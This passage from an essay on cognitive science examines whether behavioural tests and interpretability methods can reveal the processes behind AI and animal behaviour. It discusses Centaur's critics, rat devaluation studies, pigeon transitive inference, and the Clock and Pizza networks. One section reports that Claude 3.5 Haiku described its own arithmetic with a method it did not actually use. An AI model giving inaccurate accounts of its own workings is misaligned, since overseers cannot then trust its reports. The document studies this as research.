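Centaur could also generate whole sessions by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players planned ahead, some repeated whatever had recently been rewarded, and others mixed the two strategies, in much the same proportions as human players. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur did these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

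O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that other psychologists doubted this, pointing out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and gives reaction times that no person could achieve. Richardson and colleagues call Centaur at most weakly equivalent to people. These failures suggest that it isn't even weakly equivalent, because a system with the same input-output function as a person would forget the digits.

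Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, object that Centaur never takes part in an experiment. They imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can perfectly compare any two tasks, including the procedures used to do them. The demon would find all 160 experiments identical for Centaur, because in each one the model reads the beginning of a text about a participant and predicts how it continues.

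Like every comparison of processes, this argument depends on how finely the processes are described. A student who sits exams in history and physics does the same thing in both if we describe it only as reading questions and writing answers. The demon's description would likewise hide any differences in how Centaur handles a memory task and a gambling task. But Orr and colleagues are right that predicting a participant isn't the same as being one. A person in a gambling task wants to win points, whereas Centaur's training rewarded it for predicting the person's next choice, even when that choice was foolish.

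### Taking away the instructions

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu raised the possibility that Centaur predicts people's choices using only patterns in their earlier ones. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between two options, and a model can learn such habits without understanding the experiment. If Centaur relies only on these patterns, it should predict choices nearly as well without information about the task.

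In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks where it had done especially well. They removed the instructions in one condition and everything except the person's choices in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

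Centaur's ignoring the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and Ding tested Centaur as if it were a participant who should obey, but it was trained to predict participants' choices. The text still included the other keys the participant had pressed after supposedly receiving the order, so anyone predicting that person's next choice would sensibly ignore the order too.

Removing the instructions has a similar weakness, since much of the task can be worked out from the trials. A reader who sees that someone pressed J and got 50 points, then pressed I and got none, can tell that the aim is to win points. Centaur also did best with the original text on all four tasks, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof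 but that Centaur's wider programme was "not refuted". Centaur's makers had not replied to Live Science's request for comment by the time it published, but their original paper partly answers the criticism by reporting success on new experiments, which habits learned from old ones are less likely to explain.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed the information more selectively. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and examined eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

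*R* = (ln *k* − score after the change) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score for giving every option equal probability. With two options, ln *k* is 0.69. If a model's score worsened from 0.44 to 0.48, *R* would be 0.84, meaning the model had kept 84% of its advantage over that baseline.

Removing the instructions reduced *R* to 0.84 on average. Oh and Gobet then hid what the participants had seen and received, so that a number of points became "some points" and a triangle became "a shape", but kept the layout of each trial. *R* fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing, and to −0.26 when the models were given only the choices and a minimal instruction. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments and not just the participants' habits. The order of trials also affected the models in a task where each offer depended on the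 previous answer, but had little effect in a task where order was irrelevant.

These models were not Centaur, and text full of phrases like "some points" was unlike anything they had trained on, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar wording rather than the missing information. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to use only earlier choices, because the predictions of a model that did this would not have depended on what shape the participant saw.

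In another of Oh and Gobet's results, models' scores on familiar kinds of experiment gave almost no indication of which would do better on new ones. The eight models all scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the kinds of experiment they had trained on. On eighteen new experiments, their scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger models did better. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model that had received no such training.

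Da Pelo and colleagues, who designed the LAPITHS framework, tried to show that a close match with people's choices needn't come from a humanlike process. They judged that Centaur met only one of the four requirements for playing the two-step task as people do, which was to keep information in memory until the reward arrives. They gave it no credit for learning from feedback because its internal settings don't change during the game, although it can still use the results recorded in the text. They then tested five general language models without Centaur's special training on the same task, and these scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

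However, the general models had access to a file that listed which choices would pay off on each trial. People tend to choose options that pay, so a system given the payoffs in advance will match many of their choices without learning anything. When Da Pelo and colleagues hid the current trial's rewards from two of the models, those models' scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing. The comparison illustrates how two processes can produce similar scores, but it doesn't show which process Centaur uses, because Centaur had no such file.

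Companies train language models further to make them helpful assistants. A 2026 study of about 208,000 participants found that this training makes the models worse at imitating human behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. A model that gets more answers right on a test may therefore be less like the people who usually take it.

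### Easy questions, asked more than once

Most of these studies tested models that are now old, and newer models may get nearly all of the same questions right on the first attempt. A tester can then make the test stricter without making the questions harder, by asking each question several times and in slightly different words, and counting it as passed only if the model is right every time.

Suppose a system answers 97% of questions correctly at the first attempt. If its errors are random, with a 3% chance on every answer, it will get the same question right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and twenty times in a row only 54% of the time. If it instead always gets the same 3% of questions wrong, its score will stay at 97% however often the tester repeats them. A system that reliably fails on certain wordings would also lose marks when the wording changes, so the tester has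 to repeat each wording as well as vary it to distinguish these failures from random errors.

An AI system's errors may also cluster in particular types of task. A person who can follow a written argument can nearly always see which of two lines is longer, so examiners don't check. But an examiner who has tested a language model only on text has no such reason to assume it can interpret pictures.

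A model that fails on variants people find easy may lack cognition, or it may only make different mistakes from people. People also take shortcuts and fail on variants. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. The two tasks have the same logic, but we don't conclude from people's mistakes on the first that they can't reason.

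Testers who alter a familiar story also tend to choose changes that people handle easily. They could equally set tasks that models do easily and people fail, such as repeating a list of fifty digits after one reading. People's abilities would look strangely uneven on such a test, but their failures would show only that human memory is limited.

People make odd mistakes too, so a few odd mistakes are weak evidence that a model doesn't think. But that doesn't make tests designed for people valid for models. People's mistakes on Wason's puzzle are so regular that a psychologist can predict how the next group of students will do. Examiners rely on such regularities when they judge a whole ability from a few questions. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern, examiners need questions chosen for that pattern, whether or not the model thinks.

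### Whether a language model is an echo

Ned Block thought that his conversation machine only repeated what its programmers had thought of. This is nearly true of ELIZA as well, since almost everything it types comes from Weizenbaum's script or from the person it is talking to. A language model's abilities also come from people, the millions whose writing it learned from, so it might seem to only repeat what a much larger group thought of.

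Block made an exception for machines that can learn. He compared them with children, who get most of their words and much of their knowledge from other people. The conversation machine was an echo because someone had already thought of each of its replies.

Nobody thought of all of a language model's replies in advance. If a judge types four messages of ten words each, then at Shieber's rate of five bits a word there are 2²⁰⁰ possible conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A model can't store a reply for each one, so it has to put together most of its replies from what it has learned. But it can still have stored some of them, including the answers to famous tests. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular answer was stored than to ask this about the model as a whole.

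An answer can be newly worded without being original. ELIZA's question about hating the patient may have been a new sentence, but Weizenbaum had supplied the pattern. A language model, which has far more patterns to draw on, might likewise fit new names and objects into the Sally-Anne story. By contrast, when a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, it has no proof to repeat, although it may use methods it learned from mathematicians. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt is an intermediate case. The researchers decided how the 19-year-old would type, but they didn't know what the judges would ask and didn't write the answers.

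When a model repeats an answer from its training text, that answer is evidence about whoever first worked it out, but little evidence of how the model will handle a problem that nobody has written about. A tester can investigate this with a question that resembles a famous one but has a different answer, so that repeating the famous answer will be wrong. Ullman's question about a transparent bag worked because GPT-3.5 had learned from a lot of text in which nobody could see into the bag. It works less well now that many people have written about the transparent version.

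## Can behaviour itself reveal the process?

Psychologists who study animals have long designed tests on the same principle as Ullman's transparent bag. They look for a situation in which two processes that have so far produced the same responses would produce different ones.

### Spoiling the food

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. If it learned through stimulus-response, each pellet strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, and that link contains no information about pellets. If the rat is goal-directed, it has learned that pressing produces pellets, and it presses because it wants them. As long as the pellets are good, the rat would behave the same way in either case.

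The experimenter now takes the lever away, feeds the rat pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat eats fewer pellets. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

A stimulus-response rat will keep pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to weaken its link. It will slow down as its presses go unrewarded, but no faster than a rat that still likes the pellets. A goal-directed rat will press less from the start, because it can combine what it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now nasty. The experimenter has to withhold food during this test, because a stimulus-response rat that got a nasty pellet after each press would soon stop too.

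In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. Because both groups had acquired an aversion, a general effect of illness could not explain a difference between them. In both experiments, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the other group. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

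This is good evidence against a bare link between lever and pressing. It also counts against a process like the one in Lind's simulated raven, which picks up a bottle cap because that action has a high stored value. If the food became disgusting while no caps were around, the stored value would stay the same until the bird next traded a cap.

Rats don't always pass. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press in the presence of each of two signals. Devaluation had no effect on their pressing while no food came, but once pellets arrived again, the rats with an aversion to them pressed less than the others. This is what a stimulus-response system would do. Rats can therefore press levers through either process, and one rat's result may not hold for a rat trained differently.

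A rat may also keep pressing because it has not found out that the food is bad. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar water. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. Robert Rescorla found an effect without the second taste, so this may depend on the apparatus. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that in research on people, a weak devaluation can similarly make goal-directed actions look like habits.

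A drop in responding also doesn't always show that the animal reasoned about its goal. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After one bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the reward depend partly on a Pavlovian process, a learned reaction to signals of food, and that earlier actions depend on how good the animal has found the food.

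### A criterion for intentional action

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended a rule they had proposed in 1990. Under this rule, we shouldn't call an animal's action intentional without experimental evidence that it comes from a belief about what the action will achieve and a desire for that result. Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes what the action achieves, as in the looking-glass world where a cat has to walk away from its bowl to reach it.

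One way to do this is an omission schedule, which delivers food only if the animal doesn't respond. A pigeon that has often seen a small visual signal before food will peck at the signal. If pecking now cancels the food, the signal stops predicting food and the bird gradually stops pecking. Food then follows the signal again, and the bird starts pecking again. Heyes and Dickinson show a pigeon going through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

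Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a single belief by itself, because a prediction may fail when a background assumption is wrong. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and gave an example. Thirst changes how much a rat wants sugar water only if the rat has drunk it while thirsty before. An experimenter who assumed that thirst always has this effect could wrongly conclude that the rat's lever pressing was not intentional.

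Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an animal that still gets food some of the time might keep responding because it believes that responding works. Chicks in one experiment got food on about 30% of trials although they were running the wrong way. Such a belief could explain persistence, but it doesn't fit the pigeon, which starts pecking again after being fed for not pecking.

Their other objection was that the rule neglects evolution and natural behaviour. A predator's mental image of its prey, or a bee's map of its surroundings, might be a real mental state even if the behaviour it causes fails the test. That is possible, and a failure concerns only the action tested. But Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state was present. Evolution makes automatic behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so a tester has to change those surroundings to find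 out whether the animal is reasoning.

### Choosing B over D

Transitive inference is the step from "B ranks above C" and "C ranks above D" to "B ranks above D". To test it without words, an experimenter takes five pictures with no natural order, labels them A to E and shows them to an animal in pairs. The animal earns food by choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. After much practice, it sees B and D together for the first time. A always earned food and E never did, but B and D each earned food in one pair and not in another, so the animal can't choose between them just by remembering which picture always earned food.

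Von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues, in *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, found that all their pigeons chose B. Monkeys and rats do so too. It looks as if they have put the pictures in order, but Wynne (1995), in *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance*, showed that a model with no order in it can make the same choice. The model gives each picture X a value *V*(X) between 0 and 1, which changes only when the animal chooses that picture:

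*V*(X) becomes *V*(X) + *u*(1 − *V*(X)) if the choice earns food

*V*(X) becomes *V*(X) − *dV*(X) if it doesn't

The chance of choosing X over Y is *V*(X) / (*V*(X) + *V*(Y)).

The settings that best fitted the pigeons were *u* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.05. If B has a value of 0.122, for example, a rewarded choice raises it to 0.1229 and an unrewarded one lowers it to 0.1159. When all four pairs appear equally often, the values drift until the average gains and losses balance. Solving the equations for that point gives these figures:

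| Picture | Value | Chosen when it is right | Chosen when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 89% | – |
| B | 0.122 | 75% | 11% |
| C | 0.040 | 50% | 25% |
| D | 0.039 | 100% | 50% |
| E | 0 | – | 0% |

B does well because it appears beside A. The animal nearly always picks A from that pair, so it seldom finds out that B is wrong there. Overall, it gets about seven rewards from B for every unrewarded choice, but only two from D. When B and D appear together, it chooses B 76% of the time (0.122 / 0.161).

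The experimenter can now show only D and E, repeatedly. Choosing D earns food each time, so D's value rises while B's stays the same. With these settings, D overtakes B after about 90 extra trials. After 500, D's value is about 0.42 and the model chooses B 23% of the time.

A process that represents the order would not change its choice, because another trial showing that D ranks above E adds no new information. In *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) built such a process, betasort, which gives each picture a position on a line and adjusts every position after every trial, including those of pictures not on the screen. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* describes a version that also moves everything above D further up the line when D beats E, so D can't easily move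 past B.

In *Effect of stimulus orderability and reinforcement history on transitive responding in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman gave some pigeons hundreds of extra trials with D and E. These pigeons still chose B over D as often as pigeons without the extra trials. The researchers put several associative models, including Wynne's, through the same training, and the models failed to predict the pigeons' choices.

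The choice of pair matters. In *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018) gave pigeons extra trials with C and D instead, and the birds still preferred B to D. But Wynne's model also predicts this preference, because those trials raise the value of C, not D. The pigeons' performance on the training pairs became distorted, which is easier to explain if values were affecting their choices.

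Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, tested three macaques and 33 students on lists of seven pictures, A to G. The researchers first presented only F and G, for 40 trials with the monkeys and 20 with the students, so that F was the only picture that had earned a reward. They then paired F with higher-ranked pictures. On the first such trial, the students chose F about 80% of the time, as a value-learner would, but they quickly corrected themselves. The monkeys chose F less than half the time, although they had never seen the other picture before.

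The process we can infer from a response depends on what the participant already knows. The monkeys had done this task with new pictures in dozens of sessions, and had evidently learned that the first pair came from the bottom of the list. The students were new to the task, so preferring the only picture known to win was a sensible guess. The difference in their responses therefore doesn't show that monkeys represent order and students don't.

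Other experiments suggest that animals may use more than one process. Von Fersen and colleagues also trained pigeons on seven pictures and then closed the series into a loop by making the last picture beat the first. The birds still chose correctly more often than chance on all seven pairs. Neither separate values nor a single ranking can produce that result, because every picture in the loop beats one neighbour and loses to the other. The birds must have remembered something about particular pairs. According to *relational learning*, a page from Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University, some pigeons in the five-picture task seem to rely on values while others do not.

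Honey bees responded equally to B and D, as the simplest value account predicts. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) strapped about 210 bees, in five groups, into small tubes and trained them with five odours. The researchers controlled when each odour came with sugar, so the bees couldn't avoid B when it appeared with A. In Wynne's model, that avoidance gives B its advantage. Free-flying bees in an earlier study had shown no preference either, so being able to choose is not enough to make bees favour B.

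### Signatures

In 2022 Alex Taylor, Colin Allen and colleagues named this general approach signature testing. They contrasted it with success testing, in which researchers mainly ask whether an animal or machine can solve a problem. A signature is a pattern of errors, biases or limits that a particular process tends to produce.

Errors can be more informative than correct answers. A child who writes 82 − 47 = 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, the child will also write 61 − 38 = 37. Few methods of subtraction produce both mistakes. The same method gives the right answer to 85 − 42, but so does almost any other.

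A pattern of behaviour can reveal the process behind it only if rival processes would not produce it too. Animals that have learned a series usually do better on pictures that are further apart in it, and some researchers took this as a sign that the animals had put the pictures in order. But Wynne's model produces the same effect, because pictures further apart have values that differ more. *Transitive inference in animals* (Allen, 2006) describes a simple neural network that also produces it.

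Response times can distinguish processes that give the same answers. Looking up a product in a table takes about the same time whatever the numbers, while long multiplication takes longer with more digits. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether they showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the figures, by about a second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning one figure in their minds at a steady speed.

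Response times are informative only when they can vary. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the students took about 1.65 seconds to choose and tended to be faster when the pictures were further apart in the list. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes, in about 0.26 seconds, which is close to the fastest they could manage, so their times were not very informative.

A tester can also interfere with a process while it is running. Researchers did this with macaques by giving them a second task that took up working memory. In 2012, Michael C. Frank and David Barner used the same method with children in India who had learned to calculate by picturing an abacus. Doing a language task at the same time disrupted untrained people's arithmetic much more than the abacus users', which suggests that the abacus users were not calculating in words.

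Researchers can also test whether the ability transfers to new material. In *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, Phillips (2022) doubts that animals' success with A to E reflects the same ability as reasoning in adult humans, because animals need many rewarded trials while an adult can draw the conclusion after seeing each pair once. He suggests training an animal on one series and then giving it five new pictures, with a red dot marking the higher-ranking picture in each training pair. An animal that has grasped the general relation should choose correctly between the new B and D the first time, whereas one that relies on stored values would have none for the new pictures.

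### Using these methods on AI

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recommend that AI researchers learn from the mistakes of animal research. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements that his questioners made without knowing it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this by using questioners who didn't know the answer. Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to image classifiers that do as well as people until someone changes a picture in ways no person would notice.

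Poor performance on a test can also be misleading. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object in one common test, where the container used to move the object distracted them. Language models have done badly at adding long numbers partly because they receive text in chunks, so "100" may reach them as a single symbol. They do much better when the tester reduces this problem. An odd pattern of errors may therefore come from how a system takes in the question rather than how it works out the answer.

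*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) proposes a test for communication that doesn't require understanding a model's internal workings. Researchers first list mental capacities that would be sufficient for human communication, such as recognising what a speaker intends. They then give the AI experiments that reveal those capacities. Humanlike results would be evidence that it can communicate.

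The second step is the hardest, because researchers also need to know what else could make a model give humanlike results. They have one advantage over animal psychologists, because they can return a model to exactly the same state before every question, whereas a rat learns from each test.

### What experiments leave open

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input moves it from one state to another. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, another machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. The second machine might count its inputs and change its behaviour after the last one the experimenter tried.

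The experimenter can do better with a known limit on the number of states. If two machines have at most *n* states each and ever respond differently from their starting states, some sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs or fewer will reveal the difference. With ten states and two possible inputs, that means checking up to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, sequences, with a fresh start for each. With a hundred states, the maximum is about 8 × 10⁵⁹. A memory of only 100 bits can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, so identifying even a very small computer program this way is impractical.

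The psychologist John Anderson raised a different problem in 1978, during a dispute about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as descriptions. He argued that a theory of one kind can imitate a theory of the other if it is free to choose its processes. To turn a picture theory of Shepard and Metzler's task into a description theory:

1. Replace each picture with a coded description from which one could reconstruct it.
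2. Replace the rotation with an operation that changes the description of a figure into the description of the rotated figure. If *f* is the code and *T* is the rotation, the new operation gives the same result as *fTf*⁻¹, which means decoding, rotating and encoding again.
3. Change the step that reads off the answer in the same way.

The new theory predicts the same answers, and also the same response times if its operations take as long as the old theory's. The same argument applies to an order of five pictures. One animal might store positions on a line, while another might store ten separate facts, one for each pair, and retrieve the facts about close neighbours more slowly. Overtraining D and E would not distinguish the two animals.

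In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that when people checked whether a digit was in a list they had just memorised, each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. This suggested that they checked the digits one at a time. James Townsend later showed that checking all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same steady increase.

One reply to Anderson is that many such imitations are contrived. Nothing in the theory of ten separate facts explains why facts about neighbours should be slow to retrieve. Its inventor adds that detail because the line theory predicts it, and will have to add another after the next surprising experiment. This is a good reason to consider the imitation unlikely, though not to rule it out. The reply is weaker against Townsend's process, because checking several things at once, but more slowly, is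 an ordinary way to work.

Another reply is that a theory has to fit more than one set of results. Pylyshyn argued in 1979 that theories should also be judged by further constraints, such as whether the same basic operations can explain performance in other tasks. Memory is another constraint, and Allen cites Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney's example of a baboon troop with 80 members, which has 3,160 possible pairs. If the top animal fell to the bottom, a baboon that stored a separate fact for every pair would have to change 79 of them, while one that stored a ranking would have to move only one animal. If baboons adjust to such changes after seeing one or two fights, the ranking is the better explanation. Anderson himself accepted that physiological evidence might decide between pictures and descriptions.

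Dismissing an imitation as contrived is less convincing when the system was built to imitate. Nobody trained Adams and Dickinson's rats to look goal-directed, but Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people's choices, including their mistakes. Once a behavioural signature is published, a developer can train a model to show it, or a model may learn it from its training text without anyone intending this. Response times are even easier to fake, because a program can wait before it answers.

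A tester can respond by working out what else the process would do. A model might write 45 for 82 − 47 because its training data described children's mistakes in subtraction. If it has learned only a few examples, it is unlikely to write 3,733 for 5,031 − 2,764, which is the answer a child would get by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column. If it makes the child's mistake on long numbers that were not in its training data, it has probably learned the child's rule.

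## Does looking inside settle which process is at work?

A researcher who suspects that a language model subtracts by the child's rule can test this with longer sums or by looking inside the model. A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple units, called neurons, pass numbers to one another in successive layers. The researcher can record all these numbers while the model works and can also change them, which Moore's experimenter couldn't do with a sealed machine.

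### Reading and altering internal states

One way to investigate whether a model carries when it adds is to read its internal states. A researcher runs many sums through the model, records the activity in one layer, and trains a small program called a probe to tell from that activity whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the layer contains that information.

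The other method is to alter the states. For example, a model adds 27 and 64, which requires a carry, and then 18 and 11, which doesn't. The researcher takes the part of the state that seems to hold the carry in the second sum and copies it into the same part of the state in the first. If the model uses that part as the carry, it should now answer 81 instead of 91. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

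Altering a model's internal states gives stronger evidence than probing them because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no connections to anything later in the network. A probe could read the gender from it perfectly, yet the neuron couldn't affect what the model writes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. A probe checks only the first, that the state contains information about the thing represented. The other two are that the system uses that information for the task and that the state can get it wrong.

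The result of an intervention also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz instead set the selected neurons to the values they had taken during other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the question, so they probably supplied a constant that the model relied on, not information about any particular capital.

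### Two ways to add on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour face. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out how one small network did such sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different network, trained on the same task, used another procedure. Both networks place the numbers around a circle, as on the clock face, where 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180.

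The procedure that Nanda found, called the Clock, adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, and 60 degrees is where 2 is. The other procedure, the Pizza, works inside the circle:

1. Find the point halfway between 8 and 6. It lies in the direction of 210 degrees.
2. Double that angle, which again gives 420 degrees, or 60.
3. Read off the answer, 2.

The networks do this by giving every possible answer *c* a score and choosing the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for *a* + *b* are

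Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance from the centre of the circle to the point halfway between the two numbers. When the numbers are far apart on the circle, that distance is small and the right answer stands out less.

| Sum on a twelve-hour face | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
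|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, so the Pizza can't distinguish these sums. The real networks added numbers up to 58. They made up for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle was closer together on another.

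Zhong and colleagues tested their account by removing circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network 100%. They had predicted this pattern of failures from the two procedures, so the pattern is much better evidence for their account than a probe that found circles in both networks.

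Other researchers have since disputed that there are two procedures. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network follow a single, more abstract algorithm, despite differences in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons that worked on each circle as a group and found the Pizza's halfway points inside Zhong's Clock network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice.

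*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) seems to contradict them, but its results on a measure devised by Zhong and colleagues are weak evidence that its networks use the Clock's internal steps. The measure shows how little the scores a network gives its answers depend on the distance between the two numbers. Its value was 0.17 for Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock. The networks in the later study reached at least 0.976, well inside the Clock's range, but the measure covers only the scores, not the steps that produce them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that received the two numbers side by side, and its results didn't depend on distance either, although it did not use the Clock.

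Part of this dispute is about how finely to describe a process. That again depends on whether we want to predict which new pairs of numbers the networks will add correctly or which sums they will get wrong after being damaged.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The adding networks gave the same answers but with different degrees of confidence. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose responses match more completely. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every point on the grid. Two networks that draw the same picture have the same input-output function.

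Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. They then made a picture of what each neuron contributed. The bred network built the skull from orderly parts. The trained network had what they call a fractured entangled representation, in which several pieces handle what should be one feature, and each piece also affects unrelated features. They compare it to a program full of copied code and special cases. They found the same contrast with a butterfly. According to *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the patterns inside the trained network were not symmetrical, although the butterfly was.

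The difference between the two skull networks showed in their drawings only when the researchers changed the networks' connections. Small changes to the bred network were much more likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way than small changes to the other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, and that this makes it harder for them to learn and to handle unfamiliar material. This is a hypothesis, since a network that draws one picture is a very simple stand-in for a language model. But it concerns how a system will change when it learns, which a behavioural test would miss even if it covered every input.

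### A model that misdescribes its own arithmetic

A language model can also answer questions about its own methods. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its answer described a different method: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

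The model was trained on many descriptions of the schoolbook method, so it could describe the method without using it. Its explanation was also a response to a prompt, so a tester who treats it as a report of the model's internal process is still relying on behaviour.

An unfamiliar method may still be general. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on another language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that it uses the same base-ten mechanism to do ordinary sums, to find the month six months after August and to find the day five days after Wednesday. If so, the model's success with numbers gives some reason to expect success with months. It would give no such reason if the model used a separate mechanism for each, even if it had passed the same tests.

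### Too many explanations

In each of these cases, researchers settled on one account of what the network was doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of evidence allow only one such account. They trained tiny networks on XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system can compute XOR in several ways. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It might instead check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

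The network they examined most closely had only two layers of three neurons each between input and output, so they could try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as steps in a calculation. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places where the network might be running them. Both algorithms had mappings onto the network that gave perfect results under intervention, 159 in all.

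As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also must learn far more, so these results don't show how many interpretations would fit one.

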